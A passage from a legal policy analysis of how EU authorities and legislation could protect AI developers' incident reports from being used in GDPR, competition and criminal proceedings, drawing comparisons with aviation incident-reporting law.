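The AI Office and other authorities could adopt several parts of these systems without new legislation, in written arrangements like those that aviation law requires. They could agree:

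- to send a short notice that an incident has happened, where the law allows it, before considering whether to send the report itself
- to give the developer notice before a transfer, so that it can object to the release of business secrets
- to limit the report to named officials who do not work on enforcement
- to record what the receiving authority already knew about the incident
- to ask the developer for original documents and not rely on the Office's copy

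Professional secrecy would still apply, and an agreement could not excuse a French official from reporting a crime or stop a court from ordering someone to produce a document.

Data protection authorities would also have trouble promising never to act on a report, because the GDPR requires them to handle complaints. They have some discretion over penalties, however. In a 2024 case from the German state of Hesse, the Court of Justice held that an authority need not impose a fine for an infringement if a fine is not necessary to remedy it. An authority could therefore give a developer credit for a frank report in a particular case, but a general promise of immunity would be much harder to defend.

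Stronger protection needs EU legislation. The simplest change would be to copy Article 75a(8), which allows information about certain AI systems to be used only for AI Act purposes, into the rules on models. If the legislature also wanted to stop authorities from using disclosures as leads for other investigations, it would have to write that ban expressly and decide who must prove where a case came from. A general exemption from GDPR or competition fines would also need an express rule, because the sandbox exemption covers only fines from authorities that took part in the sandbox.

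Criminal trials would be the hardest to cover. The EU can set minimum rules on criminal evidence only through directives, and only as far as cross-border cases require. The aviation regulation avoided the problem by leaving criminal law to the member states, so as not to interfere "unduly" with their justice systems. A country could still ban the use of AI incident reports in criminal trials, but the ban would not bind a prosecutor in another country who had received the same report.
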